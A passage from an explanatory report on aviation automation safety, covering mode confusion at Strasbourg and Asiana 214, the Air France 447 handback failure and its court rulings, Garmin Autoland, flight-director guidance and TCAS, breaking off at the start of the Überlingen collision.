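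The experimenters also cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The 737 indicated the failure by removing symbols from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to realise what had happened, although they were looking straight at the display. As on the MD-88, pilots had to notice that something was missing.

Sarter and Woods concluded that weak feedback and incomplete mental models make each other worse. If displays show little of what the automation is doing, pilots have few chances to correct a mistaken idea of it. One participant told the researchers, "I never knew that I did not know this." Many of the situations that would expose such a mistake are rare, so it can last for years.

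Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to engage a mode after entering new targets, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But on most tasks the two groups performed similarly.

Sarter and Woods chose tasks they already suspected were difficult, so the failure rates don't measure how often pilots get into trouble on ordinary flights. A pilot who answers a question wrongly might also still recover in the air. But the study does establish that pilots can operate automation competently every day without understanding how it behaves in an emergency.

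### Strasbourg, 1992

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 was approaching Strasbourg in cloud with 96 people on board. The captain had 162 hours on the type and the co-pilot 61. They had planned an approach from the north-east, but the controller told them this would mean a delay. They accepted an approach from the south-west instead, for which they had to set the descent themselves. During his briefing, the captain worked out a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

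An A320 pilot could command a descent either as an angle in degrees or as a vertical speed in feet per minute, using the same knob and display window for both. In angle mode, 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and in vertical speed mode, 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33". According to the French Commission of Investigation's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993), one A320 descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800. It hit a mountain about a minute after starting its descent, and 87 people died.

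The flight recorders did not store which of the two modes was active, so investigators inferred it from the aircraft's motion, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). The autopilot starts to ease off as it nears its target, at a point that depends on the mode. In vertical speed mode with a target of 3,300 feet per minute, it would ease off at about 2,250. In angle mode, it would ease off at about 1,965, even at the steepest possible setting. The recording showed a figure close to 2,250, so the investigators concluded that the aircraft was almost certainly in vertical speed mode.

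The investigators could not establish why, but they thought a fault in the control unit very improbable. The captain may have forgotten to change modes, pressed an identical button beside the knob, or intended to use vertical speed and dialled in the number from his briefing out of habit. In the last case, he knew the mode but had the wrong number in mind, which is not mode confusion in the strict sense.

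The investigators also had to explain why neither pilot noticed the error for a minute. The annunciator showed the mode, with a box around it for ten seconds after the change, but a pilot could read the text only when looking almost directly at it. On the control panel, the digits were three times the size of the letters that identified the mode. The vertical speed reading turned amber about 40 seconds before impact. The flight director's bars were centred because the autopilot was accurately following the wrong target, but pilots normally take centred bars to mean that everything is in order.

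Both pilots were busy lining up with the runway, and their navigation display showed a detailed map but no side view of the descent. When the aircraft picked up speed, 28 seconds before impact, the captain extended the airbrakes and apparently did not ask why it was accelerating.

The Commission criticised the crew's monitoring, but an experiment suggests that other pilots could easily have missed the same error. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) asked 12 airline pilots to fly simulated approaches in angle mode. On one approach, the experimenter secretly triggered vertical speed mode instead. Ten of the 12 did not detect the high rate of descent until they were well off the intended path.

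The A320's certification flights had not exposed the problem. Across 50 flights, observers recorded 81 crew errors but attributed no misunderstanding of modes to the design of the flight deck.

### Asiana 214, 2013

Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, was making a visual approach to San Francisco on 6 July 2013. The pilot flying had more than 9,000 hours, but only 43 on the 777, according to UPI's *NTSB* (2013). During the descent, he selected flight level change. As AIN's *Asiana 214* explains, this commanded a climb because the crew had already set the target altitude to 3,000 feet. To stop the climb, he moved the thrust levers to idle, and the autothrottle switched to HOLD mode.

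In HOLD, the motors that move the thrust levers disengage, and power stays wherever the pilot puts it. Roger Cox, an investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), says Boeing created the mode for flexibility. On older aircraft, pilots had to disconnect the autothrottle to briefly adjust thrust.

The 777's autothrottle can "wake up" and add power when speed gets low, but not when it is in HOLD mode during a flight level change. AOPA reports that the pilot told investigators he was "astonished" that the system had let the speed fall so far. In Rushby's terms, moving the levers to idle put the automation in a state without speed control, while the pilot's mental model was still in a state with speed control.

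The crew of Asiana 214 nearly restored speed control by accident. With the autopilot off, switching off both pilots' flight directors would have returned the autothrottle to its speed mode. Some crews did this by habit on certain approaches, although Boeing's manuals didn't mention it. On Asiana 214, each flight director was off at some point, but according to the NTSB, they were never both off at the same time.

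At 500 feet the engines were still idling and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute. The pilot monitoring called out "speed" at 90 feet, when the airspeed was 110 knots. The aircraft struck a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

The NTSB found that the crew had mismanaged the descent, unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, monitored the speed poorly and started their go-around too late. It also listed as a factor that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described a complex system inadequately. FlightGlobal reported that the head of training at another large 777 operator told investigators he didn't think the HOLD behaviour was widely known among pilots.

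Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to watch the speed but argued that the autothrottle should have protected against low speed in HOLD mode. The airline had an interest in blaming the design, but its complaint is harder to dismiss because US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem before the accident, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED. The crew was still at fault for letting the speed drop on a visual approach with working instruments.

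The annunciator displayed the correct mode throughout. A pilot could have read "HOLD" and still believed the autothrottle was maintaining the speed, so making the word bigger would not have solved the problem.

### Norman's argument about feedback

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued in 1990 that the problem with automation was "inappropriate feedback and interaction", not too much automation. He compared a captain who hands the flying to an autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer. If the aircraft needed more and more correction to stay level, a first officer would probably mention it, while an autopilot would keep correcting silently until it reached its limit. Norman wanted automation to comment continually on what was happening, as a good colleague would.

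*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on Norman and reaches a similar view. It found that surprises are most likely when automation acts without an immediate command, its users have gaps in their mental models, and feedback is weak. It treats these surprises as failures of coordination between people and machines, not as the fault of pilots or "over-automation" alone. Crews usually discover that they have misunderstood the automation when the aircraft does something unexpected, which may leave them little time to recover.

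Norman's argument fits Strasbourg well. The autopilot could have kept all its functions if its displays had made the wrong descent obvious. His argument fits the MD-88 case less well, because feedback would have come too late to prevent the mistake, and the better remedy was to change how the modes worked. If Norman counts that change as "interaction", his claim covers much of automation design and is no longer mainly about feedback.

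A captain who believes the wrong mode is active is still legally in command but temporarily has limited practical control. Delegating to an autopilot is therefore not automatically as safe as delegating to a first officer, and the same concern applies to an AI advisor that changes without its users noticing.

### Do the remedies work?

Airbus made an easily justified display change after Strasbourg. The window now showed "-3300" instead of "-33", so pilots could no longer confuse the two settings over a decimal point. This fixed only one confusion. In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), the Commission of Investigation noted that all new-generation aircraft relied on small text to show their modes. It asked regulators to set clearer criteria for flight decks and to recommend experiments for testing them.

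Airlines and pilots already reduce the number of modes informally. Woods and Sarter heard from airlines that restricted some features, and the pilots in the 737 study were proficient in only some of the modes. This gives pilots less to remember but doesn't help when the automation enters an unfamiliar mode by itself. Rushby's results support a more selective approach, in which designers remove the mode changes that pilots wouldn't expect.

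Call-outs are a procedural check in which one pilot announces a mode change aloud so that the other can verify it. The Strasbourg crew did not call out the mode changes at the start of their descent, and the Asiana pilot did not announce HOLD. These two accidents don't show how well call-outs work, because that would also require figures for crews who skip them and land safely. On the Asiana flight, a call of "HOLD" would have helped only if one of the pilots had known what it implied.

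Training can fill gaps in mental models. Experienced pilots did better on some of Sarter and Woods's tasks, which is modest evidence that practice helps. Some participants could recite facts about the automation but failed to apply them in flight, so training has to include the awkward situations themselves. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that new systems needed more time than they had. When training improved, airlines tended to shorten it rather than raise proficiency. The problem has outlasted decades of such training. Flight Safety Foundation's *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* reports that the FAA was still citing persistent "vulnerabilities of flight crew automation management" when it drafted new guidance.

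The best accident figures are for the ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is in danger of hitting the ground but does nothing about modes. Air Inter had not fitted one to the Strasbourg aircraft, partly because of false alarms in French trials during the 1970s. The investigators calculated that it would have given a useful warning about 18 seconds before impact. Pilots took five or six seconds to react on average, and stopping the descent took up to seven more, so the warning would probably have come in time. The investigators cautioned that an average doesn't predict what one particular crew would do. At one major airline, crews did not abandon the approach after 60 percent of about 300 alarms.

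In the United States, crashes in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground averaged 2.8 a year in the five years before 1975. Airlines installed the warning system between 1974 and 1976, and from 1979 to 1990 the FAA's account lists such crashes in only two years. Changes to air traffic procedures may explain part of the drop. In two incidents resembling Strasbourg, though, the system alerted the crew to the wrong descent mode. Because no airline crew intends to hit the ground, it could do this without any information about what the pilots had intended.

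## Handing control back: the loss of Air France 447

Even a pilot who reads every mode correctly must be able to take over when the automation stops. On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic. The aircraft was an A330 whose engines and control surfaces were working normally. Within a minute the pilots had flown it out of its flight envelope, and less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection it hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. The accident is evidence against the idea that handing work to automation is safe because a person can always take it back.

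### Planned, requested and sudden handback

In a planned handback, the pilot chooses when to take over. Before landing by hand, for instance, the pilot flying checks speed, height and thrust, takes hold of the controls and only then disconnects the autopilot. In a requested handback, the automation is still flying when it signals the pilot to take over, usually because it is close to a limit. Norman wanted roughly this from an autopilot that has to correct more and more. After a sudden disconnection, the pilot learns from an alarm that nothing is steering the aircraft.

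Each kind of handback succeeds only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm becomes unavoidable

Before a planned handback, the pilot has already noticed and understood the situation. A takeover request lets the pilot start doing this while the automation is still keeping the aircraft safe. After a sudden disconnection, the pilot has to notice, understand and act without that protection.

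The time available depends on the condition the automation leaves the aircraft in and on what the pilot does next. A bad first reaction can use up most of that time.

### From disconnection to impact

Flight 447 carried a captain and two co-pilots so that they could take turns resting. The captain left the cockpit at about 2:02 Universal Time, in a planned handover between people. In the briefing, the co-pilot who was flying described the turbulence, the cloud and the warm air that kept them from climbing. But the captain did not say outright which co-pilot would stand in for him, and he left no instructions for crossing the band of storms ahead. The co-pilot flying had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, and the co-pilot monitoring had 4,479.

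Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes. BEA reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders.

| Time | Seconds after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by autothrust |
| 2:10:16 | 11 | The pilot monitoring says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 2:10:36 | 31 | The left airspeed display becomes correct again, at 223 knots |
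| 2:10:51 | 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| About 2:11:06 | About 61 | All three airspeed displays agree, at 185 knots |
| About 2:11:42 | About 97 | The captain returns |
| About 2:11:45 | About 100 | The stall warning stops after 54 seconds |
| 2:14:28 | 263 | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

The pilot flying immediately said "I have the controls". The aircraft had begun to roll to the right, and he corrected with large sideways movements of the stick, almost from stop to stop, while also pulling it back. Within ten seconds the nose had risen from 2.5 degrees in the cruise to 11 degrees, and the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute.

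An airliner near its maximum altitude can climb that fast only by giving up speed. At Mach 0.8 an A330 moves through the air at about 460 knots. If its speed is *v*, and thrust and drag cancel out, climbing a height *h* reduces the speed to √(*v*² − 2*gh*), where *g* is gravitational acceleration. A climb of 3,000 feet cuts its speed from 460 knots to about 380. Flight 447 climbed about that far, from 35,000 feet to 38,000.

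The pilot monitoring noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose to about 6 degrees above the horizon, which slowed the climb but didn't stop it. When the continuous stall warning began, he applied full thrust and pulled back on the stick again. By the time the captain returned, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees.

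Léopold Sartorius, who led the investigators' work on the aircraft's systems, told a forum in 2012 that the nose was still above the horizon and the engines were close to full power. He said that these pitch and thrust readings alone did not make it easy to see that the aircraft was stalling (Rosenkrans, 2012, *Time to Reflect*).

BEA simulated the flight without the pilot's inputs. The aircraft would have rolled gradually further to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. The simulation is valid only for about the first 50 seconds, which is long enough to show that the disconnection did not itself put the aircraft into a climb or a stall.

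The time condition makes it clearer that the handback failed because the crew didn't understand the problem in time. They noticed the disconnection immediately and the loss of airspeed readings within 11 seconds, and pushing the stick forward takes a second or two. But they had at most about a minute and a half to work out what was happening, because BEA thought it was doubtless already too late to recover when the captain came back. All three airspeed displays were working again about a minute after the disconnection, but by then the pilots had a much worse problem.

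During those four minutes, the co-pilots controlled the aircraft more directly than at any other time in the cruise, but they had very little practical command of it.

### Why no message named the airspeed failure

The A330's flight control computers include a check specifically to detect blockage of several Pitot probes. It detected the blockage and put the aircraft into alternate law. A maintenance message linked to this check identified the probes, but the cockpit's central message display listed only consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law. It did not show that the computers had rejected the airspeed readings.

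The display has seven lines and ranks messages by priority. As one system after another dropped out, the list changed too quickly for the crew to make much sense of it. The display also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have suggested that the danger was flying too fast.

This display normally lists the actions pilots should take, and they learn to read it once the flight path is under control. But the pilot monitoring began reading it out while the aircraft was climbing steeply. He found no useful action there and switched his colleague's instruments to another source of air data. The original source was about to recover, so the switch kept a false airspeed on his colleague's instruments for longer.

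An alert for leaving the selected altitude added to the confusion, sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. The autopilot disconnection alarm was also far more noticeable than the falling airspeed. According to Rosenkrans, the investigator Sébastien David told the forum that the crew therefore detected the problem through the disconnection, a consequence of the fault.

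Both pilots said aloud that the speeds were wrong, so the words "airspeed unreliable" alone would have added little. A clear message could still have shown that their other alarms had the same cause and included the procedure to use. BEA thought the crew probably saw an accumulation of separate failures and never realised that they had a fairly simple one.

### Why lowering the nose restarted the stall warning

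The stall warning gave misleading signals twice, for different reasons.

In the first few seconds, the stall warning sounded twice, for less than a second each time, when it should have continued for several seconds. The angle of attack that triggers the warning depends on the Mach number and is higher at low speed. When ice lowered all three Mach readings, the computers raised the threshold to about 10 degrees, well above the aircraft's real angle of attack at that moment. The ice that disconnected the autopilot therefore also cut short the warning about the pilot's reaction to the disconnection. A shared cause like this undermines a safety calculation that assumes failures are independent.

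The second problem came from the warning's 60-knot cutoff, which exists to prevent false alarms when there is too little airflow for the angle-of-attack sensors to work. In the deep stall it reversed the meaning of the warning:

1. At an angle of attack above 40 degrees, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots. The computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled.
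2. When the pilot lowered the nose, the angle of attack fell and the measured speed rose. The computers accepted the readings again, and the warning restarted because the angle was still far above the threshold.
3. When the pilot raised the nose, the measured speed fell and the warning stopped.

A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. The pilot flying responded to the renewed warning with a nose-up input at least twice.

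This trap did not cause the stall, because it began only after the warning had sounded correctly for 54 seconds, when the chance of recovery was already slight. It probably confused the captain more than the co-pilots, because he entered the cockpit within seconds of the warning stopping and then heard it start and stop again, without having seen any of the events that led to it.

### Other crews with the same failure

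The BEA studied 13 cases before flight 447 in which A330s and A340s at five airlines lost airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in all 13, and every crew later regained the use of it. The longest continuous loss of a speed reading in those cases was 3 minutes 20 seconds, more than three times as long as any on flight 447, so shorter failures do not explain why the other crews survived.

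The 13 crews did not survive by following the procedure for unreliable airspeed either. The investigators found no sign in the recordings or the crews' accounts that any of them had applied it, or even the short list of actions that pilots are supposed to know by heart. Four crews had not correctly identified the problem. Statements from crews in 17 similar events, two of them among the 13, also suggested that crews rarely used the procedure. Some could not decide which procedure applied with so many warnings, and others saw no need for one about doubtful airspeed because they were sure the readings were wrong.

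Pilots kept these flights safe by holding close to their cruise attitude or descending. Apart from deliberate descents, they stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. The stall warning sounded in nine of the cases. Many crews found it surprising and tended to disbelieve it, but five deliberately descended after hearing it, one of them by 3,500 feet.

Two of the crews re-engaged the autopilot when two speed readings agreed, but both readings were wrong. An autopilot using a false low speed could have made control movements that were dangerous at the aircraft's real speed.

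The most revealing comparison is a TAM flight on 12 November 2003, whose startled crew made a similar first mistake but survived because they responded to the stall warnings. BEA described the flight separately because it had no report from the crew. At least two of the A330's probes iced up at 36,000 feet. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose reached 13 degrees and the angle of attack reached 10. But each time the stall warning sounded, the crew pushed the nose down hard. The load on the wings swung between almost twice the aircraft's weight and slightly below zero, but the altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

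We can't estimate the odds of surviving such a failure from these cases, because the investigators could use only events with enough data, and by definition the 13 flights had all landed. The cases do show that the official safeguard was hardly working. Airbus, Air France and the regulators had treated the risk as under control because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its path. Each safe landing seemed to confirm this, although the crews had landed without using the procedure.

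Like the one for MCAS, the safety case was weak because it assumed that pilots would diagnose the failure quickly and respond correctly. On that assumption, it classed the loss of airspeed readings as major. EASA had reviewed the icing events and decided not to require different probes. Airbus and Air France had already chosen to replace them, and work on the first aircraft was finished on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident.

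### Pitch and thrust as a safe fallback state

A pilot without airspeed readings can still control airspeed, because in steady flight at a given weight and altitude, a particular pitch and thrust produce a particular speed. Under Airbus's procedure, the crew switches off the automation, sets a pitch and thrust from memory, and then looks up more exact values for level flight in a table. The memorized settings are meant to keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope while the pilots find the table.

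Those settings were not clearly a safe fallback state at 35,000 feet. The pitch pilots were to memorize was 5 degrees, twice the 2.5 degrees at which flight 447 had been cruising. Raising the nose by 2.5 degrees at 460 knots would start a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute (460 knots × sin 2.5°). The engines probably couldn't have sustained that climb so close to the aircraft's maximum altitude, so the speed would have begun to fall. Five degrees was far safer than the 11 degrees the pilot reached, but at that altitude it was suitable only for the short time needed to open the table. Some pilots considered the procedure inappropriate at high altitude, and their doubts seem reasonable.

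The wording also discouraged its use. Air France told crews to carry out the memorised actions if the failure "dangerously affected" the flight. Pilots generally took this to mean a risk of hitting the ground, and they had trained for the manoeuvre at low altitude.

Leaving the nose alone would have been simpler and probably sufficient for the first minute. In alternate law, the A330 holds its flight path almost steady when nobody moves the stick forward or back, but it does not hold its wings level, so a pilot has to correct the roll gently by hand. Autothrust had been reducing power just before it disconnected, and the engines stayed at 84 percent of their reference fan speed when level flight needed about 95. The aircraft would gradually have lost speed, and BEA warned that an A330 in this condition could eventually stall without anyone touching the stick.

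So there was a safe fallback state, which was to hold the cruise pitch, add a little thrust and keep the wings level. A person had to set and maintain it, but it would have eased the time condition in two ways. The pilots would have needed only to recognise that the airspeed was unreliable, which they did in 11 seconds, and could have worked out the full explanation later. The time before harm would also have increased from a minute or two to, very likely, as long as the ice lasted.

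This works only if the response is close to automatic, because a fallback that depends on a correct diagnosis is of little use to a crew that can't make one. The BEA concluded that pilots must rehearse memorised actions until noticing the anomaly is enough to trigger them.

### Pilot error, startle, training and design

To separate this crew's mistakes from more general weaknesses, BEA asked whether another crew would have done the same in their position, and concluded that for much of the sequence it would have. Any crew would have been surprised, other crews hadn't used the procedure, and others had dismissed brief stall warnings. Even the first pull on the stick had a precedent in the TAM flight.

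That pull may also have been an attempt to regain height that the aircraft had never lost, since the iced probes had made the displayed altitude drop by about 300 feet.

Why he kept pulling is still hard to explain. The investigators suggested that he was absorbed by the roll or the messages, was acting on an earlier wish to climb above the cloud, or was overloaded, but they couldn't determine which. Pilot error is therefore the best explanation for how this flight differed from the 13 others, but it doesn't explain well why the other defences failed.

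The pilot monitoring recognised the climb and had a chance to correct it, but his instructions did not include a specific pitch or altitude. An A330 pilot can't easily see how the other is moving the sidestick, so he may not have known how strongly his colleague was pulling. He briefly took control at 2:11:37, and the pilot flying took it back almost immediately. They did not agree aloud on either change of control.

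Startle explains well why the first inputs were so abrupt. The pilot flying had also been worried about the storms for some time, and the captain seemed unresponsive to his concerns, according to Flight Safety Foundation's account of the investigators' findings. But startle is a weaker explanation for what the pilot flying did 40 seconds later, and the crews who kept their aircraft level had presumably been startled too.

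Training helps explain why the pilots did not recover despite almost a minute of correct stall warnings. All three had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season, but that exercise had no failure messages, and flight 447 had many. The co-pilots had practised approaching a stall at about 10,000 feet, in exercises where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. Full thrust is a large part of the remedy at that height, but at 38,000 feet the engines had too little power to spare, and only lowering the nose could have worked.

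Their training also taught them to fear flying too fast. Theory courses gave the high-speed stall as much attention as the ordinary stall, and associated shaking of the airframe with both. On an A330, this shaking occurs only near an ordinary stall. The pilot flying apparently mistook it for a sign of excessive speed, since he later reduced thrust to idle and tried to extend the airbrakes. Airbus's training manual even said that the aircraft's protections made it unnecessary to practise recovering from unusual attitudes, without accounting for flights on which those protections would be missing.

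The cockpit design also contributed. Nothing displayed the angle of attack, and once the computers had rejected the airspeeds, the only specific stall warning came through a loudspeaker in a noisy cockpit. People under heavy workload often fail to notice sounds, particularly sounds that conflict with what they see. The flight directors may have made this worse by displaying nose-up guidance at times. Poor displays explain the failure to recognise the stall better than they explain how the aircraft entered it, because the instruments did show the climb and the pilot monitoring read it correctly.

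Training and design deserve the most weight because they affected every A330 crew and airlines and manufacturers can change them. They can't fully explain the accident, since 13 crews with much the same displays had kept control. BEA made 41 recommendations, including practising stalls by hand at high altitude, building surprise into simulator exercises, and considering an angle-of-attack display for pilots. More broadly, it criticised the assumption that a crew will always be able to stabilise the aircraft and then diagnose the problem, which fails when surprise prevents them from doing either.

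### The court rulings

French courts have disagreed about Air France's and Airbus's responsibility for the accident. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. The court found that they had committed errors of "imprudence" but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors appealed.

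On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France and fined each the maximum of €225,000. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, so the conviction may not be final. Airbus said the ruling contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions and the earlier acquittal.

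The word "solely" seems hard to reconcile with the investigation. Five of the six events in BEA's summary of the accident are things the pilots did or failed to do, but most of the factors it offers to explain those events concern training, cockpit displays, and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. An investigator can trace the stall to a pilot's control inputs while a court holds the companies that trained the pilot and built the aircraft responsible. BEA does not assign blame, and its findings neither settle the legal question nor depend on the answer.

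If the conviction stands, a company that relies on handback as a safeguard can't assume that its responsibility ends when the automation returns control to a person.

### Systems that take over from the pilot

Some aircraft systems do the opposite and take control when a pilot can't act in time. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance is the simplest kind. A pilot who has lost consciousness in a hard turn, or is concentrating on a target, may not respond to an alarm. The system doesn't have to diagnose why the pilot isn't responding, because the same recovery works whatever the cause. It then returns control to the pilot.

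Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for smaller aircraft, does far more. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) explains that a pilot or passenger can start it with a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot does nothing for a certain time or if the cabin loses pressure. It picks an airport, flies there, announces the emergency by radio, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines, so its safe fallback state is an aircraft stopped on a runway.

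On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, Autoland engaged automatically, and the aircraft landed safely near Denver. Garmin described this as the system's first use in an emergency (Sweeney and Ali, 2025, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*).

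Both pilots were awake and watching when Garmin Autoland landed their King Air, and the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that neither had been incapacitated. AVweb's early report, *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, mistakenly said that the system had rescued an aircraft whose pilot could no longer fly, because Autoland's automatic radio messages had announced "pilot incapacitation". The landing is therefore evidence that the system can complete its task in a real emergency, in cloud and ice and over mountains, but not that it can detect when a pilot needs rescuing.

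One success is also weak evidence of reliability. A system that failed in 19 of 20 emergencies would still have a one-in-twenty chance of handling its first one correctly. Certification is stronger evidence, and in September 2026 the FAA and EASA certified Autoland for another aircraft, the Pilatus PC-12 Pro (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). By October more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, but the Colorado flight remained its only recorded activation in service, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026).

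A rescue system of either kind would probably not have saved flight 447 unless its designers had planned for iced probes. A computer that needs airspeed to fly an approach would have received the same false readings as the autopilot. A more modest system could have held the last pitch and a suitable thrust, since neither depends on the probes. The A330 already did part of this by keeping its path nearly steady when left alone, but the pilot could override that with the stick. A system able to stop him would have had to detect his error reliably, and the computers on Qantas flight 72 had overridden pilots who were right.

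The King Air pilots faced a milder form of this problem. They could have taken back control at any time and were ready to if Autoland malfunctioned. But their operator described the system as "binary (all-or-nothing)". They couldn't take over the radio or choose the airport while leaving the rest to the automation. There was ice on the aircraft and mountains below, and the pilots didn't know why they had lost pressure, so they judged it safer to leave everything to the system than to take it all back at once.

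## Automation that advises rather than controls

Autoland flies the aircraft itself. A strategic AI advisor doesn't act on its own conclusions, so it more closely resembles the aviation systems that give pilots information or guidance and leave the controls to them. Pilots can refuse bad advice from these systems, but they may also follow it. On Air France 447, one such system may have encouraged the pilot flying to keep the nose up while the aircraft stalled.

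### The flight directors on Air France 447

The flight directors stayed engaged when the probes iced up, while the autopilot and autothrust disconnected and needed a pilot to re-engage them. The flight directors' guidance bars disappeared from the displays when the airspeed readings conflicted and came back on their own when conditions allowed. In BEA's reconstruction, the bars returned four times in the 42 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

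When the flight director bars first returned, they guided the pilot back towards the cruising altitude. By their second return, the flight directors had changed to a mode that holds a vertical speed. The pilot's mistaken inputs already had the aircraft climbing at about 6,000 feet per minute, and that rate became the target.

The bars returned for the fourth time four seconds before the continuous stall warning began, and stayed for 53 seconds. The target was now a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, and the horizontal bar indicated that the pilot should raise the nose slightly further. For most of the stall warning, a loudspeaker was announcing a stall, which requires lowering the nose, while the main display was guiding the pilot to climb.

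The guidance was easy to believe. Because the bars vanish when the data are bad, a pilot has some reason to think that their return means the data are good. The airspeed readings were in fact recovering, but that didn't make a climb sensible. The bars are also green and in the middle of the display, where they attract attention. The change of mode appeared only in the annunciator's small text, and neither pilot called it out.

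Following the bars could have led the pilot towards a pitch of about 12.5 degrees. By an unlucky coincidence, this is also the figure in the stall warning procedure for take-off, and the BEA suggests that the match may have been one of the few things that made sense to him.

BEA varies in how confident it is that the bars influenced the crew. It says the pilot probably tried to follow them, and the aircraft symbol did stay close to the bar. Elsewhere it is unsure whether the crew followed the guidance during the stall warning, or even noticed the bars disappear and reappear. In its summary of causes, it says only that the bars may have led the crew to believe their actions were right. The flight recorder did not store the position of the bars, so the investigators had to calculate it.

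The bars may help explain why the pilot kept pulling back on the stick, but they can't explain the first pull, because the nose had already risen to 11 degrees before they first returned. The crew never started the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which includes switching the flight directors off. BEA asked EASA to review whether the bars should reappear without pilot action, and whether they should disappear or show suitable guidance during a stall warning.

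### Displays, recommendations and instructions

Advisory systems differ in how much of the decision they leave to the pilot. Some only display the situation, as weather radar does, and the pilot chooses what to do. Others recommend an action, such as a route around a storm, that the pilot is free to reject. Others give an instruction that the pilot must follow unless there is a strong reason not to.

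The same words on a screen can be a recommendation or an instruction, depending on the rules and habits around them. A flight director formally gives recommendations, but pilots follow it so routinely that in practice it comes close to giving instructions.

Recommendations are quicker to use than displays of the underlying facts, but they can hide those facts. On flight 447, a display of the angle of attack would have shown the stall directly. The guidance bars showed only which way to move the nose, so the pilot couldn't tell from them that their target was a climb the aircraft couldn't sustain.

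### How collision avoidance produces an instruction

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) provides both a display and instructions. Large airliners worldwide must carry it. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, explain how it works:

1. Once a second, TCAS sends a radio query to nearby aircraft. Their transponders reply with their altitude, and the time the reply takes gives their distance.
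2. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and estimates the time until they are closest. Two aircraft that are 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 40 seconds.
3. If it predicts a collision within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, a voice says "traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns yellow. This traffic advisory helps the pilots find the other aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre.
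4. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. A voice says, for example, "climb, climb", and a display shows the required vertical speed. The pilot disengages the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand.

To choose between a climb and a descent, TCAS calculates the result of each and picks the one that leaves more separation. It then selects the gentlest manoeuvre that achieves a minimum separation. It never advises a turn, because it can't measure the other aircraft's direction accurately enough.

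The calculation assumes that the pilot takes five seconds to respond and then accelerates at a quarter of *g* to a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute. If an aircraft in level flight receives a climb instruction 25 seconds before the closest approach, a pilot who responds as assumed gains about 460 feet by then, while one who takes ten seconds to respond gains only about 335.

When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate over a data link so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. If both units select the same direction at once, the unit on the aircraft with the lower identification number keeps its selection and the other unit switches to the opposite direction.

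This coordination is the main reason pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller has told them to do something else. Each manoeuvre is safe partly because of what the other crew is doing, and a controller who doesn't know about the TCAS instructions may send both aircraft the same way. German investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, wrote that the system provides for only one procedure after such an instruction, which is to follow it. The airline association IATA says crews must immediately notify air traffic control if following the instruction takes them away from their clearance.

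TCAS is officially advisory. It has no information about terrain, dangerous weather or aircraft without transponders, so pilots may refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft. The term "resolution advisory" overstates their freedom to refuse in other cases.

### Überlingen, 2002

The rule was less clear on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner were on a collision course at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling the traffic while a colleague rested. He noticed the conflict late, and 43 seconds before the collision he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Before he finished speaking, TCAS instructed the same crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend.

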